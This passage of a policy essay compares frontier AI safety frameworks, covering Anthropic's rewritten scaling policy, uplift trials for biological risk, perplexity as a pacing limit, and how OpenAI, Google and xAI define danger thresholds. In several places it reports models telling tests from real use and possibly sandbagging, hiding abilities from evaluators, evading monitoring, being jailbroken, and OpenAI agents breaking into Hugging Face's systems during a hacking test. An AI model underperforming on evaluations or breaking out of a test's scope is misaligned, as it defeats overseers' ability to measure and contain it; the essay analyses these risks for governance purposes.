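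Finding that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked these abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but he said he had felt the pressure himself.

Karnofsky's account suggests that under an if-then commitment, staff may still be tempted to play down a danger before a launch, but at the point when they decide whether the model has reached the threshold. He was defending a change he had championed, but his account is more credible because it also admits something unflattering about his employer. The pressure he describes doesn't necessarily justify a weaker rule, since it is also a reason to keep the rule and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

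### Was the old promise binding?

Critics objected most to the loss of the promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a question of trust and discusses whether Anthropic broke promises it had benefited from.

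Some people had relied on those promises. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy as an explicit commitment and urged outsiders to hold the company to it. The commenter thought Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent. Another disagreed and cited Karnofsky's 2024 report, in which developers delay if their safeguards aren't ready.

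Karnofsky replied that he had never expected such policies to make one company pause voluntarily. The 2023 proposal he helped develop allowed a developer to continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks, provided it said openly that continuing was unsafe. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise its policy. He acknowledged, though, that people could easily have taken the policy as a firm promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

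He also defended the change on its merits. A company that commits itself years in advance may have to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards. If Anthropic paused alone, it would probably look alarmist and encourage its rivals, because it could not yet prove to skeptics that its models were dangerous. He believed the old policy's influence had come mostly from a public goal that the leadership supported, and much less from the threat of a pause. A goal that staff believe they can reach might therefore achieve more than a stricter one they consider impossible.

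There is a little evidence for this. Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

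The rewrite kept some promises to delay. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic must hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race among several companies, when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

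The critics are right that the policy lost its clearest constraint. Anthropic could revise its promise, so it was never as binding as a law, but breaking or rewriting it at least exposed the company to public criticism. The company can now go ahead in more circumstances without breaking a promise.

### After the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers and request reviews. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current in mid-November.

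Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both changed the definition of automated AI research, which Anthropic admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company now meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if its AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly largely because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

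Doubling the speed means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so the company would have to improve 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. The doubling must be relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady, the company would not have met the threshold.

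This is very different from a biosafety level. The second route describes how fast an entire company is progressing, so testing a single model can't show whether the company has met it.

Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model. However, Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected.

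The nonprofit evaluator METR had access to confidential data when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public could not see the confidential data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

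Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that clearly required it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but called for a slower pace and for laws to enforce it. The pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. But it doesn't cover training, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

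## Can anyone test whether a model has reached a level?

Nobody can directly measure whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon, in the way that inspectors can measure the airflow in a laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September, describes the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-1. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. No company can test this by having someone try to make one with the model's help, so testers use safer tasks and then judge what the results imply. This works well for models far below the threshold, but the evidence has often been ambiguous for models close to it, where the answer determines what the company has to do.

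### From a threshold to a verdict

Testers first describe the threat by deciding what the attacker already knows, how much time and money they have, and which steps would be hard without help. They then choose proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills. In biology, these range from exam questions about failed experiments to weeks of work in a real laboratory.

The next step is elicitation, or drawing out everything the model can do. Testers turn off its safeguards, give it tools, try different prompts and let it make many attempts. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. That is dangerous if the user can tell which answer is right. Some of Anthropic's early tests left out elicitation techniques, including this one, which is known as best-of-N.

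Testers also need to know what people could do without the model. A model that can give detailed information about viruses provides little uplift if a textbook would help just as much. Uplift trials compare participants who use the model with similar participants who do the same tasks using only ordinary internet sources.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the results show the ability that the threshold describes. If novices with the model do twice as well as novices without it, is that "meaningful" help? Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts have no agreed answer. Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same trial and assign different levels.

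### The May 2025 decision

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. Part of the evidence came from its own uplift trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials found the model gave novices notable help with acquiring a bioweapon.

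Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift trials for being short and having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Chance can easily produce an impressive result in groups that small. Suppose five of ten people succeed with a model, and two of another ten succeed without it. The model appears to make success 2.5 times as likely. But if the same seven people would have succeeded with or without the model, randomly dividing the 20 into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favor about 17 percent of the time.

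A small trial can justify a precaution without establishing that a model is dangerous. If Anthropic didn't need to apply ASL-3, it wasted money and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists. But wrongly leaving it out could have helped someone cause mass deaths, so it made sense to require less evidence for applying ASL-3 than for deciding against it. A government that wants to impose the same safeguards on every company would need a stronger case.

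### What larger trials found

Researchers have since published two larger studies, both using models from around mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues tested novices at a computer, and Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology questions and programming problems | Five laboratory tasks that model stages of producing a virus |
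| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main result | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2 percent with models completed the core tasks, against 6.6 percent without |

Experts with only the internet also took four of the tests in the computer study, and novices with models beat them on three. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, so part of the difference may have come from effort. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

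Hong and colleagues found much less benefit in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results did not know which group anyone was in. Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence of three tasks.

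The trial had too few successes to show that models were useless. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without, but the tasks turned out to be harder than that, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

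Other results suggest that models helped somewhat. When growing cells, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

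The two studies differ partly because written answers don't test manual skill. People often call this kind of skill "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and some people saw the trial as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from inexperienced attackers.

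A reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates this interpretation. Researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND studied participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials at a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed during the physical work.

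But according to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method on their final attempts, so the success rate for the physical work may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 percent), rather than 12 in 56 (21 percent). The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, though, in which case 41 percent would be too high for everyone else.

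Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the trial's weak result to bad advice from the models, and find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Their work shows that the advice has improved, but not how much more novices could accomplish with it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defense. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

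### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for cases where its tests show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the models were safe. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the models were dangerous.

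Easy tests are better at ruling an ability out than at establishing it. Suppose 99 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of harmless ones would pass a quiz. Someone who initially considers a model equally likely to be dangerous or harmless should lower the chance that it is dangerous to about 5 percent if it fails, but raise it only to about 55 percent if it passes. Once models improve enough to pass every such quiz, testers no longer get the failures that were their best evidence of safety, and the passes are only weak evidence of danger.

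A harder test could narrow the range, but laboratory trials take so long that their results are out of date when they arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial was over. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The reanalysis followed in November. Astronomers could sensibly wait for better data on 2024 YR4 because the asteroid stayed the same while they waited, but AI testers get results for a model that its developer has already replaced.

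In September 2026 Anthropic reached a firmer conclusion about the lower threshold, judging that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 abilities. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. The uncertainty is now about CB-2, and trials for that threshold would be even harder to run. Researchers can recruit 153 novices by advertising around Boston, but very few people have the skills that a CB-2 model would replace.

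After the verdict on CB-1, Anthropic applied different safeguards for different users. It offers the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and only to vetted organizations as Claude Mythos. It kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As with biosafety levels, the precautions depend on the user and the activity as well as the hazard.

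### Automated AI research

In principle, a large and fast enough trial could measure how much a model helps novices. The threshold for automated AI research is harder to test because companies also disagree about how to define it, and some have changed their own definitions.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out this level was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An entry-level researcher's job includes noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, asking colleagues for help and deciding what to try next. A model may pass every programming test and still be unable to do these things, so someone who knows the work has to judge whether the model could do the whole job.

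Before making that judgment, Anthropic had committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It released the report on Opus 4.6 the same day. As with biology, the company took a precaution because it was unsure.

Anthropic has also redefined the threshold repeatedly. The rewritten policy, adopted two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6, described acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI abilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

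The April clarification matters a lot. For a company whose computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, doubling overall progress means a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement in one year. If AI doubled only the pace of work on algorithms, the improvement would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold. The same company could therefore have crossed the threshold under one reading of the February text but fallen well short under the other.

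To check for acceleration, Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one score. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time from the models' results. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group that created the index, explains that Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the internal tests.

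Even a reliable index would not show why progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's public index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. But this near-doubling roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Anthropic's definition depends on the cause, so someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help, which no one can observe.

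Anthropic's latest determinations illustrate the problem. In September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. METR's test results were consistent with this. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 similarly in November, a day before it announced that the company as a whole had met the threshold.

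### Other ways to get a wrong answer

A benchmark stops being informative once most models score close to the maximum, a problem called saturation. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical limit at about 93 percent, so even a much better model than GPT-4.1 could score only slightly higher.

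Testers can write harder questions, but then the result depends on which version they use. LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark, has a successor with more realistic tasks and written answers instead of multiple choice. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that accuracy was 26 to 46 percent lower on the new version, depending on the model. If a company set its threshold at 80 percent on the old test and then switched to the new one, the same model could go from above the threshold to below it.

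Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that this had become more common. A model that deliberately did badly on a dangerous task would appear safer than it was. Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on the task and seeing whether its performance jumps, but they would have to do this for every ability that concerned them. Anthropic recently became less confident about how its models behave. In the September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue the wrong goals, as low instead of very low, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

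Users also discover abilities after a model's release. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outperformed novices using the same kinds of models, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. People will get better at using AI, and companies will build tools around it, some of them for biology. A trial that accurately measures a model's uplift today can therefore underestimate the uplift the same model will provide in two years.

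### One number instead of many tests

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposed measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge collection of data, and that companies should therefore track how well their models do this.

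During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate its perplexity, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and N is the number of tokens. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.39. Its perplexity is e<sup>1.39</sup>, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

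OpenAI measures this on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability the model gives the correct token rises from about 37 to 47 percent.

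Perplexity does well on two of the three tests drawn from asteroid ratings, because it is a measured quantity and anyone with the same model, text and software can repeat the calculation. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs.

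Pachocki acknowledged several difficulties, including comparing loss across companies, connecting it to specific abilities, and accounting for advances outside pretraining. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the exchange of data and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

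The first is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, lists examples with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Approximate log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
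| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below a pretraining score of 0.90, slightly better than GPT-4's. They could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was considerably more capable and was one of the models that novices used in both biology studies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit near GPT-4's score would therefore have barely slowed the company during that period. It would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

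*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much a limit might slow progress by studying models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores did, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If leading companies are similar, a limit could at most halve the speed of their progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

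Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Under a limit, they would want their models to look worse at prediction than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick.

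The third objection is that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. If the limit ended, or someone stole those methods, AI could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit because it would gain time, and would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

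OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the losses themselves. An independent body could fix this by giving every company the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think would be fairly easy. Working out what a particular loss means for public safety would be much harder. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's source code does not show whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, and nobody could have inferred the results of the two biology studies from it.

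Perplexity is therefore better suited to limiting the pace of pretraining than to defining a hazard level. It could serve as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues suggested for training compute. Each time a model reached an agreed value, it would undergo a new round of dangerous-capability tests. oaoage reports that Kaplan wants to track a combination of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry people, but Anthropic has repeatedly struggled to define the last one.

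Any of these measures would need someone to enforce it. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's proposal does not name an adjudicator. They suggest that technical auditors read the companies' training code and data, and further train a suspicious model to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden.

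## Have companies and governments settled on common levels?

Companies and governments have not settled on a common scale. Each developer writes its own levels, tests its own models and decides what the results mean, so the same model could cross a threshold under one company's levels but not under another's. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York now expect large developers to have safety frameworks, but mostly let each company choose where its levels begin. US officials forced two models off the market in June 2026, apparently without using a published level.

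### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three AI abilities: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, not already possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It is still studying five other abilities, including deliberate underperformance on safety tests.

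Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is at High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. A model is at Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model.

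The first version of the framework, from 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that these did little, because OpenAI was willing to release Medium models and every decent model had reached Medium. But the essay also says the lower levels were useful for thinking about how models differed. Without them, a model just short of High gets the same rating as a harmless one, which is an extreme case of the range compression Cox found in risk matrices.

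OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework at the same time. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles the risks of persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

### Google's critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, covers Google DeepMind's models. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. These levels cover weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. The April version added "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe harm.

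Google sets an earlier alert threshold for each critical level, so it has time to respond before a model reaches that level. If a model sets off the alert but is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold.

The numbers in Google's scheme are easy to misread. Its levels for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation are all called "level 1", and none of those categories has a level 2. Google also recommends a security level for each hazard level, based on RAND's five-step scale, with security level 2+ for a model at level 1 for weapons but security level 4 for a model at level 1 for fully automated research.

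Google includes likelihood in its thresholds more openly than OpenAI does. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if its help would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before a release, Google may also consider how widely it will offer the model, how often people have attempted that kind of misuse, and what competitors already offer. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own release adds little danger. Whether Google may release a model therefore depends partly on its rivals. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be somewhat subjective.

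### Colored zones and refusal rates

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework that sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and must control who uses the model. In the red zone, they should suspend its development or deployment.

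The laboratory's own tests that month found no model past the yellow line for cyberattack. For biological and chemical dangers, the testers could not rule out that most of the models they tested were in the yellow zone. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent the same month and rated it High for biological risk. The two groups tested different models, so their ratings don't contradict each other, but it is unclear whether "yellow" and "High" mean the same thing.

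Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits in the framework it published in August 2025. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. Its answers must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe.

These limits are easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful help", since an outsider with the same questions could repeat the test. But the first one measures how often the model refuses, not what it can do. A model that could explain how to make a dangerous virus would pass if it refused 97 of 100 requests, while a much weaker model would fail if it gave useless answers to 10 of them. The limit is also a poor guide to what a persistent user could get. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 would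 have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Would one model get the same rating everywhere?

The companies' thresholds for cyberattack show how much their wording can matter.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Protect the weights; have safeguards against misuse before release |
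| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards for this level |
| Google, level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Review the remaining risk before release; security level 2+ recommended |

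OpenAI's testers can give a model a well-defended computer system and see whether it breaks in, while Google's have to estimate what attackers would do with the model and how much damage would follow. If a model could find serious flaws in any web browser, but browser makers used similar models to fix the flaws within hours, it might reach Critical under OpenAI's definition and stay below level 1 under Google's. A model that helped thousands of mediocre criminals write better extortion software could reach Google's level 1 but not OpenAI's Critical, since it might add billions of dollars in expected harm without automating a whole attack.

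Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack. Yet the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, announced in April 2026, set off the process that led to a presidential executive order in June, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The companies' definitions for automated AI research can be compared more precisely. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is whether AI lets the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress. Google's lower threshold requires progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates and gives no number.

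Suppose AI tripled the pace of progress at all three companies. A generation of models that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take just under 7 weeks. Anthropic would probably have reached its threshold. OpenAI would not have met this test for Critical, which requires a generation every 4 weeks. It could still reach Critical by building an AI agent that was superhuman at research. Google would have to decide whether a tripling was substantial. OpenAI's rule at Critical is to halt development, while Google recommends security level 3 at its own threshold.

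The companies also compare their models against different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, and that baseline stays fixed as newer tools spread. A model released in 2026 can therefore be rated High even if it helps no more than models already on the market. Such a model might also reach the critical level under Google's rules, but Google could cite the existing models as a reason to release it.

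### The first model at Critical

OpenAI has recently had to apply its High level for cyberattack risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players hack into a practice system to find hidden data. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. OpenAI began planning as if every new model could reach High for cyberattack, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in that category.

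OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

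Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the computer. It also combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system.

This is better evidence than companies can get for biological weapons. Testers can watch a model carry out the dangerous act itself in a closed environment, and the software's makers can confirm that the flaws are real. The rating still required judgment, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", while OpenAI described attacks on a few targets and concluded that its evidence as a whole met the threshold.

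OpenAI's next actions are harder to check against its framework. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify those safeguards or give details of the tests.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, it announced that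 Astra was at Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI did slow down, and it described its new safeguards in some detail. For instance, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders had no published standard for judging whether 91.5 percent was enough. They also can't tell how much of the delay was due to the level, because OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

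Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023. Anthropic had rewritten its own policy in February, when its leaders thought models might soon reach its higher thresholds. Companies have good reasons to update old definitions, but a government that had written OpenAI's "Critical" into law would now be relying on a term that the company is revising.

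### How reviewers compare the frameworks

METR, one of two groups that have compared the frameworks systematically, checked which elements each policy contains. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies, all of which state who is accountable for the policy and how they will update it. Nine say how often they will test, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to trying to draw out a model's full abilities. xAI's policy did not count toward any of the last three totals.

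A checklist shows whether a company has made a promise, but not how specific the promise is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to score how specific the promises were. They compared 12 frameworks with 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each framework on each criterion.

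Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The table shows the median and this best-practice score for each subject.

| Subject | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
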